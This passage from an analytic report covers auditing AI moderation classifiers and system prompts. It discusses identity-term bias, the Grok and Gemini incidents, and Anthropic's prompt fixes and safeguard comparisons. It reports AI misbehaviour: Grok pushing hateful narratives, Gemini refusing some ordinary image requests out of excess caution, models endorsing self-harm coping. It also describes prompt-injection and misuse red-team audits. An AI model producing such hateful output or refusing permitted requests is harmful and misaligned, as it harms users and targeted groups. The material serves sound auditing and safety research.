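Classifiers can also learn to treat identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" or "disabled" as signs of abuse, because these words appear in a lot of abusive text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested for this in five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google sister company that makes the Perspective API. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, so the results describe older versions of these services.

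One experiment swapped a single term in each sentence, for instance replacing the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmless sentences scored an average of 0.24 higher with "gay" than with its counterpart, which is enough to move a sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. The broader label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of the five.

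The shortcut may come from training data like HateXplain, one of the test collections, where 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for minorities were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data will make few mistakes in testing if it treats those terms as evidence of hate. When a sentence is ambiguous, this is sound statistics, because a filter that is unsure should consider how often similar sentences are hateful. But the reasoning doesn't apply to a plain statement such as "I'm gay", where the rest of the sentence already shows that it isn't hateful.

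Google's service did worst. In a set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services also missed many hateful statements that avoid the expected words. One example in the test data links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race. To see which words led to errors, Hartmann and colleagues masked words and measured how the scores changed. Terms such as "gay" and "jews" contributed to false positives, while cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful statements pass.

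A filter that seems lenient toward a group may be failing to protect it, as in the Hindi test cases described earlier. Terms for Latino people generally scored lower than "white", but the services also tended to miss more of the hate aimed at Latino and Asian people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of such hate.

The choice of test set again makes a large difference. In one collection, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless statements and missed 75.4% of hate, while in another it wrongly flagged 42.3% and missed 20.6%. The labels are also open to dispute. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the false positives, they judged 2% to 13% to be hateful after all, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

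In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) looked only at harmless text, including descriptions of films and television shows. They divided each group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole collection, so a value above 1 means that a service wrongly flags text about that group more often than text in the collection overall. Across five services, seven of the nine groups scored above 1 overall, including men and white people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. Services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hate. An auditor who records only "blocked" would miss this difference, which is likely to affect the remedy.

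The ratio makes it easy to compare a strict service with a lenient one, but it can mislead. Rates of 2% against 1% and of 40% against 20% both give a ratio of 2, yet the second affects 20 times as many people. The overall rate also includes the texts about the group. If half the collection concerns one group, and a service wrongly flags 3% of that half and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 2% and the ratio is only 1.5, although the service wrongly flags texts about the group three times as often as other texts.

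Reclaimed slurs are even harder, because members of a group use them in friendship while others use them as insults. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested filters on 300 social media posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use. Across the systems, agreement with the annotators was lowest for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed, and was mostly no better than chance.

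Some of this disagreement comes from the design of the test. The annotators had to assume the author belonged to the group, and a filter given only the post doesn't have that information. WildGuard was also built to judge requests to chatbots, not posts. But products often have no information about who is writing either, so the same users lose out.

Chance and Chang also added a line to the policy text of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, to allow reclaimed language. Its average score for reclaimed uses fell by 0.13, but its score for genuine insults also fell, by 0.06. The filter agreed with the annotators more often, mainly because it had been flagging too much before. It was no better at telling the two uses apart and was more likely to let a genuine insult through.

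### When both errors fall on the same group

False positives mostly harm a group's members by blocking what they write, while misses expose them to abuse. A filter can be both too strict and too lax with the same group. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both failures occur because filters judge a message by its vocabulary rather than by what it does. A gay man's post about his own life contains words that the filter associates with abuse, while a carefully worded attack on him may not.

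Even a message with no suspicious words can be harmful. Sabadin and colleagues imagine someone telling a 13-year-old "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is innocent if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present, but it may be grooming if it comes from an unknown adult. A filter that reads one message at a time has to treat the two cases alike.

Their tests in eleven languages show how a group can suffer both errors at once. Each score in the table is the share of harmless test cases that a system flagged plus the share of implicit hate that it missed. A system that flagged cases at random would score 100 at any threshold, since flagging more cases would raise the first share as much as it lowered the second. The Hindi cases are in Latin letters, as people often write the language online.

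| System | Language | Harmless flagged (%) | Implicit hate missed (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | English | 41.3 | 15.0 | 56.3 |
| | Arabic | 43.4 | 49.7 | 93.1 |
| | Hindi | 22.7 | 72.1 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 34.8 |
| | Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 92.1 |
| | Hindi | 19.9 | 77.1 | 97.0 |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7 | 0.7 | 61.4 |
| | Arabic | 69.0 | 15.9 | 84.9 |
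| | Hindi | 56.7 | 40.0 | 96.7 |

PolyGuard misses more harmful messages in Arabic than in English and also flags more harmless ones, although its training data included Arabic. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because a stricter setting would catch more harmful messages but flag more harmless ones, and a looser setting would do the reverse. Reducing both requires a filter that better distinguishes harmful Arabic messages from harmless ones.

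A bigger model isn't enough either. The larger Qwen3Guard did much better than the smaller one in English and eight other languages, but barely better in Arabic or Hindi, so the gap between languages grew as the average improved. People can judge these cases, since individual native speakers scored about 28 in Arabic and 16 in Hindi on the same scale.

These figures come from the same deliberately difficult test cases as before, and all three systems were designed to check requests to chatbots rather than to moderate hate speech. Sabadin and his co-authors have ties to a company that develops the kind of behaviour-based moderation they recommend. They have not yet tested whether that approach would treat languages more evenly, and their evidence for it is much weaker than their evidence that the present filters fail.

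### Why two fair-sounding rules conflict

If harmful content is more common in posts about one group than in posts about another, a company generally can't keep both its filter's false positive rate and its precision equal across groups, though both sound like basic fairness. Equal false positive rates mean the filter wrongly blocks harmless posts about every group at the same rate. Equal precision means a flag is equally trustworthy whichever group the post is about.

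If p is the share of posts that are harmful, t the share of harmful posts that the filter catches and f its false positive rate, then

precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

If two groups have the same t and f but different p, precision must differ between them. In the invented example below, group A's figures come from the imaginary classifier described earlier. People abuse group B four times as often, and the filter has the same t and f for posts about either group.

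| Per 10,000 posts | About group A | About group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 400 |
| Harmful posts caught (90%) | 90 | 360 |
| Harmless posts flagged (2%) | 198 | 192 |
| Precision | 31% | 65% |

More than two thirds of the flags on posts about group A are wrong, compared with about one third for group B. The company could lower group B's precision to group A's 31% by flagging 792 harmless posts about group B instead of 192, but group B's false positive rate would then be 8.25%, four times group A's. Or it could keep both false positive rates at 2% and catch only 87 of the 400 harmful posts about group B. Both promises would then hold, but the more heavily abused group would have far less protection. Improving the filter for group A instead would break the first promise, because group A's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% while group B's stayed at 2%.

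Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it produces a filter that never flags a harmless post. In the similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, the two sides relied on incompatible measures. Test sets can hide the conflict. Hartmann and colleagues made half of the examples for every group hateful, which is sensible for comparing error rates but removes the difference in p between groups that a live service would face.

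The choice between false positive rate and precision should depend on what happens after a flag. If the filter only blocks the post, the false positive rate matters more, because it measures how likely a harmless post is to be blocked. If a flag can also lead to a warning or a suspended account, precision matters more. An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results, since a filter that fails on one may well pass on the other.

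## Testing system prompts and other added instructions

A system prompt is part of the input for every answer, so one badly chosen line can affect all of them, whereas a classifier leaves most conversations unchanged. The effect of a system prompt is also harder to notice, because the user receives a fluent answer and has nothing to compare it with.

Developers train models to give system prompts priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes the usual ranking, from highest to lowest: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and text from tools such as web search. This ranking is meant to make the model ignore planted instructions, such as text on a web page telling it to email the user's chat history to a stranger. But the same training makes it hard for a user to talk the model out of a bad instruction from the operator.

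Instructions can come from software as well as from the developer, the operator and the user. Anthropic's published prompts, for instance, mention a reminder that may appear in long conversations to keep the model following its earlier instructions. An auditor who has only the hospital's own prompt may therefore not see everything the model reads.

### The same person described in two places

*Position is Power*, by Neumann, Kirsten, Zafar and Singh, tested whether a model behaves differently when information about the user comes from the system prompt instead of from the user. The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B. They described users with 50 descriptors from categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive, including race, religion, political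 opinion, union membership, health and sexual orientation.

In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of 50 audiences, once with the audience named in the system prompt and once with it named in the user's message. A separate program scored every description for negative sentiment. For each group, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative scores across the audiences. They averaged these gaps over all the groups, separately for the two placements, and subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average. A positive result means that sentiment varied more across audiences when the system prompt named the audience.

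| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

A difference of 0.335 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. When the system prompt named a socialist as the audience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that centrists serve to preserve an unequal status quo. When it named a nationalist, the model said that centrists lack courage. When the user's message gave the same identities instead, both descriptions were neutral and almost interchangeable. GPT-4o mini showed no effect. When the prompt only hinted at an identity through tastes and habits, the effect on both Claude models was about half as large, and the smaller Gemini model showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

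The title attributes these differences to position, but the wording differed too. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt named the audience and included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction probably caused some of the slant, since it reads like a request for it. A cleaner test would use exactly the same words in both places.

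The measure depends on the two most extreme audiences out of 50, so a single odd answer can widen the gap. It shows how much the audience matters, but not whether system prompts make descriptions more negative overall.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked the models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. They compared rankings using *Kendall's τ*. Four cases make six pairs. To calculate τ, take the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by six. Identical rankings score 1. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user's message said the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. Only B and C changed places, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With the system prompt version,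 the model also imitated African American English without being asked to.

For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, rankings differed more from those given with no identity when the system prompt stated the identity than when the user's message did. With prompts that only hinted at the identity, the larger models' rankings shifted more when the hint was in the user's message. This is weaker evidence of harm than the descriptions, because the identity belonged to the person asking, not to the patients. A changed ranking therefore doesn't show that the model favoured or penalised anyone of that identity. The researchers don't judge which rankings were fair.

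All six models date from 2024, and later studies have mostly addressed a slightly different question. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's race. Each changed the models' behaviour, but signals for the same group gave different average results. An auditor who tries only one phrase, such as "You are talking to a Black person", could therefore reach a conclusion that another phrase would contradict.

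*The Personalization Trap* (2025) put user profiles in the system prompts of 15 models, much as a memory feature might, and tested the models' emotional understanding. The profiles changed some answers in systematic ways. But the first profiles combined several traits, contrasting a full professor at Stanford with an adjunct at a regional university, for example, so the researchers needed simpler ones to isolate the effect of demographics. Neither study establishes how large the gap between the two positions is on the models of late 2026, so auditors shouldn't apply the 2024 figures to them.

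### Case reports: Grok and Gemini

In the early hours of May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt for the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to dozens of posts, including some on unrelated subjects, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025). Because the replies were public, users noticed within hours.

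xAI confirmed part of the cause. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, it said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It did not publish the wording. The version in circulation came from Grok, which told users that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly treats this as weak evidence, since chatbots can invent details about their own instructions.

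The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit caused Grok's comments questioning how many people died in the Holocaust. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process, and that xAI had blamed another unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. xAI promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and public copies of Grok's prompts.

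Those public copies misled people two months later. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), so the new line seemed an obvious cause.

xAI gave a different explanation. Its statement, reproduced in *Groks instructies*, traced the fault to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* points out that the old instructions were separate from the lines xAI had added publicly.

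Willison (2025) quotes xAI's description of how it found the cause. The company ran *ablations*, removing or changing one part at a time and watching what happened. It blamed three lines: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. The combination is a plausible cause, because a bot that has permission to offend and copies the tone of a hateful thread will tend to produce more hate.

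The statement includes no test results, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed. The edit history that Neumann and colleagues collected offers some indirect support for xAI's account. xAI deleted the public "politically incorrect" line on July 9 but added a similar one on July 12, which suggests that it did not think the first one was to blame. (Neumann and colleagues attribute the July episode to "unauthorized changes", but that was xAI's explanation in May.) Someone who reviewed only the public file would have missed the lines that xAI blamed, which appeared only in the full prompt that its software assembled and sent to the model.

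In February 2024, Google's attempt to correct a bias in Gemini went wrong. When users asked for pictures of historical figures such as German soldiers of 1943, Gemini drew some of them as people of colour. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Users posted the results on social media, and on February 22 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended.

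Raghavan's post did not quote any instruction. Users had circulated text that they said came from Gemini. The text told the model to add genders and ethnicities to picture requests that didn't specify them. Such an instruction would explain the pictures, but the "tuning" Raghavan mentioned can also mean further training, so the instruction is unconfirmed.

Google had a reason to intervene, because image generators often reproduce stereotypes. But added instructions can also make stereotyping worse. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators that use a language model to interpret the request, and ran them with and without their default system prompts. Removing the prompts weakened the link between neutral requests and a particular gender, and sharply reduced the number of demographic words in the language model's text. The default prompts were meant to improve picture quality,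 so a reader looking for bias could easily have missed them.

### When the system prompt is the repair

In a case Anthropic documented, a system prompt instead made a model's answers safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a June report on safety tests, found that the new model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm somewhat worse than its predecessors. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute and was quicker to name a diagnosis the user had not mentioned. Before launch, Anthropic rewrote the system prompt of its chat site, Claude.ai, to address these faults.

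In the main test, another Claude model played a user at risk over several messages, and Anthropic counted the conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations through the API with no system prompt and in 96% on Claude.ai. The margins of error were 14 and 6 percentage points, which suggests only about 40 to 50 conversations in each condition, but chance can't plausibly explain such a wide gap. The decline from earlier models is less certain, because Claude Mythos Preview scored 70% without a prompt, with a margin of 13 points. The evidence for that decline comes more from the experts who read the conversations than from the scores.

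The experts found the faults by reading test conversations, and Anthropic then wrote instructions to correct them, so the new prompt may suit the test better than it suits real users. The model also still sometimes agreed that self-harm works as a way of coping, a fault that Anthropic found less responsive to prompting and that the new prompt left largely in place. In September, Anthropic added an instruction aimed at this behaviour for Fable 5.1, but its *System Card* (2026) for that model again reports only partial success.

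The repair slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Across all the sensitive subjects in the June tests, Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 96.9% of harmful requests without the prompt and to 98.5% on Claude.ai. It refused 0.01% of harmless requests without the prompt and 0.49% on Claude.ai. Per 10,000 test requests of each kind, that is about 157 fewer harmful answers and 48 more needless refusals. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in real traffic, so the exchange is less favorable there than at equal numbers, where most people would accept it.

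Some of the new instructions also involve contested judgements. The June prompt bars Claude from giving drug doses or combinations, even to someone who wants to take a drug more safely, though Claude may still give information that could save a life in the moment. Some people who work in harm reduction would object that this withholds advice that might make the drug less dangerous for someone who will take it anyway.

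All of this applies only to people who use Claude.ai. A companion app or school tutor built on the API uses the same weights without the added instructions, unless its developer writes similar ones. In the September tests, Fable 5.1 showed the same gap, handling 60% of conversations appropriately through the API and 94% on Claude.ai. Anthropic encourages but does not require developers to add comparable safeguards, and a small firm may never read this recommendation, which appears on page 80 of a safety report.

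On Claude.ai, the system prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, but Anthropic warns that the model on the API may still recommend one that has closed. The imaginary hospital's prompt covers only tone, length and drug doses, so a nurse who mentions thoughts of suicide would get the model's default response. The hospital could copy Anthropic's published prompt, but that might not reproduce the chat product's behavior.

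Anthropic says it wants to fix these faults in training, which would protect people however they reach the model. Until then, anyone auditing a product built on the API has to test that product directly, because scores from Claude.ai are no evidence of how it behaves.

### Finding the instruction responsible

Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of how their system prompts affect behaviour. Anthropic's comparisons are an exception, but they test the prompt as a whole. An auditor has to change the lines separately to find out what each one does.

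1. Obtain the full text that reaches the model, preferably from the operator's logs of real requests. Text that a chatbot reveals about itself is only a lead.
2. Divide it into separate instructions and write down what each one should change.
3. Write paired prompts, for example ones that differ only in who is asking.
4. Run the complete prompt at least twice, to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
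5. Delete one instruction at a time. In a separate run, reverse it. Leave everything else alone.
6. Confirm any effect on new prompts, and repeat the test whenever the text or the model changes.

Reversing an instruction can reveal something that deleting it does not. If deleting "be polite" changes nothing, the model may be polite without it. If replacing it with "be rude" then makes the model rude, the auditor knows that the model responds to instructions about manners, and that a bad edit to that line could do damage.

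Suppose the hospital's assistant gives a full answer to 90% of questions when the user is a nurse and to 70% of the same questions when the user is a care assistant. After the auditor deletes the instruction to address clinical staff, the figures are 88% and 83%. The gap has fallen from 20 percentage points to 5, so the instruction accounts for 15 points. The other 5 come from the rest of the prompt, other layers or the weights. Whether the 15 points are a value distortion depends on the standard. The hospital may have good reasons to give care assistants less detail about drugs, but it would struggle to defend the same gap on questions about fire exits.

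Deleting one line at a time can fail when two lines have the same effect. The invented figures below show how often a bot gives abusive replies with two instructions, A and B.

| Instructions present | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 8% | 0% |
| B only | 8% | 0% |
| A and B | 9% | 8% |

In the middle column, deleting either A or B alone lowers the rate only from 9% to 8%, so both lines look almost harmless. Adding each line to an otherwise empty prompt would reveal its effect. In the right-hand column, adding either line alone does nothing, but deleting either one removes the fault. An auditor who runs both kinds of test will catch both patterns. The three lines xAI identified could fit either pattern, and the company's statement does not give enough detail to tell which.

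Testing a 40-instruction prompt by deleting one instruction at a time takes 41 versions, including the original. With 200 test prompts and five repeats of each, that is 41,000 answers. Testing every pair of deletions would add 780 more versions. When a fault is already visible, it is faster to delete half the prompt, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving. This finds the line responsible among 64 in six rounds, if that line causes the fault on its own. With 40 separate tests at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, an auditor should also expect about two harmless instructions to appear harmful by chance, so the confirmation in step 6 matters.

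Prompts change often enough to make old results unreliable. Neumann and colleagues found that within months Anthropic went from allowing fiction with sexual or violent themes, within limits, to prohibiting graphic versions. A change of model also calls for a new test. In June, Fable 5 scored 96% in long conversations about child safety on Claude.ai, compared with 88% through the API without a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on Claude.ai, scoring 85% compared with 92% through the API.

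### Reviewing prompts in confidence

Outsiders can't run these tests on a prompt they can't see. *AISPA* proposes that developers submit system prompts to independent auditors, who would keep the text confidential, check it before the product launches and publish only whether it passed. If a prompt failed, the developer would get a detailed report with suggested corrections.

The proposed review was tried out on prompts from 88 commercial products. Most of the prompts had leaked or been published on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model first picked out instructions that might help or harm users. Six trained reviewers then checked its suggestions, and three experts made the final decisions. They sorted the instructions under eight headings: honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for users' choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm,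 and fairness. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed.

Of the 88 products, 34 had problematic instructions. One prompt told the model never to say it was an AI, and another told it to refuse guidance or support to users who kept raising emotional topics. A less forgiving standard than the unanimity rule would probably have given a higher count. The experts set aside 29 instructions as a grey area, including one never to suggest ending a conversation, which many people would call manipulative. Only 21 products had protective instructions under all eight headings.

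Counts of protective instructions are less informative. Anthropic had the highest average, at 62.3 per product, but its prompts are long, and longer prompts have room for more instructions of every kind. The model that made the initial selection was also Anthropic's, so that step would be worth repeating with another company's model.

The more basic limitation is that reviewers read the instructions without testing what they do. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), a critical review of bias research, notes that a model's behaviour does not always reflect the values stated in its system prompt. An instruction that looks harmless can also have a bad effect. *AISPA* lists adapting the tone to the user's needs as an example of a protective instruction. The sentence in *Position is Power* that told models to stay true to the user's identity might well have passed review on the same grounds, yet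 it accompanied some of the most slanted descriptions in that study. This kind of review is good at finding obviously bad instructions, but finding the less obvious ones requires ablation.

If companies published their system prompts, users could see why a product behaves as it does, and researchers could test each line without asking permission. *AISPA* cites a survey of 109 participants by Neumann and colleagues, in which nearly 90% wanted more transparency about system prompts. Publishing prompts also helps the public hold companies accountable, as when reporters spotted a new line about political incorrectness in xAI's prompt.

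Companies reply that publishing a prompt helps attackers get around its safety rules and helps competitors copy the product. The first objection has some force for a prompt that lists exactly what a filter looks for, but much less for one that tells a chatbot to hide that it is an AI. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, including the safety instructions, so publication is at least workable for a large company. A compromise would be to publish everything except the few lines that would help an attacker, and show those to a reviewer in confidence.

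Neither arrangement alone would have caught the July fault at Grok, because a software update added the harmful lines after any review of the prompt would have taken place. Publishing a prompt also doesn't rule out the company secretly changing it for selected users. A certificate would be of little use unless it covered the complete text that reaches the model and lapsed when that text changed.

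A strict rule against unreviewed edits would also slow down repairs. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI quickly changed the system prompt to limit the damage. Waiting a week for an auditor's approval would have left users with the worse version for that week. A sensible rule would let companies make urgent changes immediately, provided they log the old and new text and submit both for review within a few days.

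## Running the same weights with and without safeguards

Deleting a single instruction shows what that instruction does. A developer can test a whole set of safeguards the same way, by running the same weights with the safeguards on and off. Any difference larger than chance must come from the safeguards, because nothing else has changed.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card comes close to making this comparison. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, advanced AI development, and *distillation*, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When one of these classifiers fires, Claude Opus 4.8 usually takes over.

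### Scores with and without the safeguards

The card's summary lists scores for both versions on four of its capability tests. In the two SWE-bench tests, the model fixes and adds to real software. In Terminal-Bench, it carries out jobs that programmers do by typing commands, and in OSWorld-Verified, it does tasks on a desktop computer. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
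|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

Fable 5 scored about 1 point lower than Mythos 5 on average, excluding the tasks that the classifiers block most. Outside those tasks, the safeguards seem to make the model only slightly less useful to programmers.

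One of these is ProgramBench, which gives a model a finished program and its documentation and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden checks, depending on how many sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. Anthropic reports no score for Fable 5 because the cybersecurity classifiers block the core task. If Opus 4.8 took over on every task, Fable 5 would presumably score about 5 points below Mythos 5. On the API without fallback, where a flagged request gets no answer, it might score close to zero.

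The gap is far wider in tests of attack skills. Given a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 built a working attack in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic gives no Fable 5 scores for its cybersecurity tests either, because it says the classifiers fire so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus. If so, the safeguards lower the success rate on this test by nearly 80 percentage points, as Anthropic intended.

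For harmless users, the more worrying omission is Fable 5's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. The card's summary gives only 66.0% for Mythos 5 and 56.9% for Opus 4.8. A hospital that chose Fable 5 in June because of the 66.0% would have been relying on the score of Mythos 5, which it probably couldn't get. At launch, most biology questions to Fable 5 went to Opus, so the hospital's own result might have been nearer 57%.

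### Why Fable 5 lost points on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is the only one of the four tests for which the card says how often Fable 5 switched models. Opus took over in 20.9% of trials, or 93 out of 445, and finished the job. If the switches fell on tasks at random and did no damage in themselves, Fable 5's expected score would be

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9.

It scored 84.3. The shortfall of 2.6 points amounts to about 12 trials.

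One explanation is that the flagged tasks differ from the rest. It isn't enough for them to be harder, though. If they were equally hard for both models, the remaining tasks would be easier than average, and Fable 5 would make up the loss there. What matters is how far Opus falls behind on the flagged tasks. If M and O are the scores that Mythos 5 and Opus would get on those tasks, and q is the share of trials flagged, then

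Fable 5's score = 88.0 − q × (M − O).

This equals 84.3 only if Opus trails by 17.7 points on the flagged tasks, compared with 5.3 points over the whole test. That is quite possible, since the classifiers flag work that resembles hacking and Opus is much weaker at hacking.

The handover could also hurt performance. On ExploitBench, another test of attack skills, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. If flags on Terminal-Bench come equally late, Opus takes over a plan and half-edited files produced by Mythos's weights. It might lose time working out the plan, or it might benefit from the stronger model's start.

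The shortfall may also be luck. If all the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 / 445) = 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. Even if the safeguards had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the full 3.7 points between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 about one time in nine. It would produce a gap of 2.6 points about one time in four.

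The trials aren't independent, because each model attempted the same 89 tasks five times. In a related test of scientific work, Anthropic found that on two thirds of the tasks, a model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Repeating such a task adds little information, so the margin of error for how a model would do on new tasks is wider than 2.3 points. Comparing the two versions task by task would remove the variation in difficulty and probably give a smaller margin for the safeguards' effect on these 89 tasks.

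Anthropic has the data to check this, because Opus 4.8 also attempted all 89 tasks from the beginning. The company could look up its results on the tasks that triggered a switch. If Opus did clearly better when it started those tasks itself, the handover would be the likely cause of the weaker results after a switch. Forcing a switch partway through some unflagged tasks would be an even better test, because the classifier would not determine which tasks were switched.

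Mythos also outscored Fable on a later version of the test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points on each. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error. The older pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 45% and 42%. Three gaps in the same direction make it likely that the safeguards lower scores on this kind of work, although the size of the effect is still unclear.

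The card gives no fallback rate for this newer test. Opus 5, one of the substitutes for Fable 5.1, scored 52.3%. If switching to Opus 5 were random and harmless, it would have to happen in about 59% of trials to explain the gap. Without the rate, readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 switched very often or scored unusually badly when it did. Publishing the rate beside each score would take almost no effort. Anthropic does this for a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs, an outside tester. Fable 5 never fell back in that test, so its results reflect the shared weights alone.

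### A paired test of a safeguard

The June card does contain some properly paired tests of safeguards against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the model will read. In one, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, both with and without Anthropic's additional safeguards. For Mythos 5, the safeguards cut successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 8 to 11.

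The results are no evidence that the safeguards made the model less safe, although it looks less safe with them on when results are counted by scenario. Anthropic traced the difference to scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. It then ran a *paired permutation test*, which randomly swaps the "on" and "off" results within each scenario, repeats this many times, and counts how often the shuffled results differ by at least as much as the real ones. They did about 45% of the time, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

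With Opus 4.8 in its thinking mode, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. They could add little to Mythos 5, because its weights already resisted nearly every attack without them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a layer will have the same effect on a new model as it had on the previous one.

### Testing for misuse with the safeguards on

Most of Anthropic's evidence about how Fable 5 behaves comes from tests of Mythos 5. In the main audit, other models played users and set up awkward situations in about 2,900 sessions, and a judge model scored the results. Anthropic says this assessment covers the model itself, not the systems in which people use it. In the launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment (roughly, how well its conduct matches what its developer intends) would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is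 the same.

That reasoning holds only while the shared weights generate the answers. Once a classifier fires, Opus answers instead. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic more accurately describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of the two models.

To partly fill the gap, Anthropic ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on. The investigator, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, tried to get help with misuse from Fable 5, the standard Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. All three models ran behind the classifiers Anthropic was using in its products in early June. The investigator ran about 440 investigations per model, with at most 50 actions in each. Fable 5 switched to Opus in more than half of the transcripts, and overall it was less open to misuse than Opus 4.8.

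This is reassuring but a little odd, because Opus wrote Fable 5's answers to the flagged requests. Fable 5 could do better than Opus only if the shared weights handled the unflagged requests more safely, or if the switching disrupted the attacks. The main audit found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 about equally open to misuse, which gives some support to the second explanation. The smaller audit can't show which explanation is right, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 differ in both weights and classifiers. To find out, Anthropic would need to run the same 440 investigations on Mythos 5 with the classifiers off. The main audit's results can't be used for this comparison, because that audit used many more scenarios and a second investigator.

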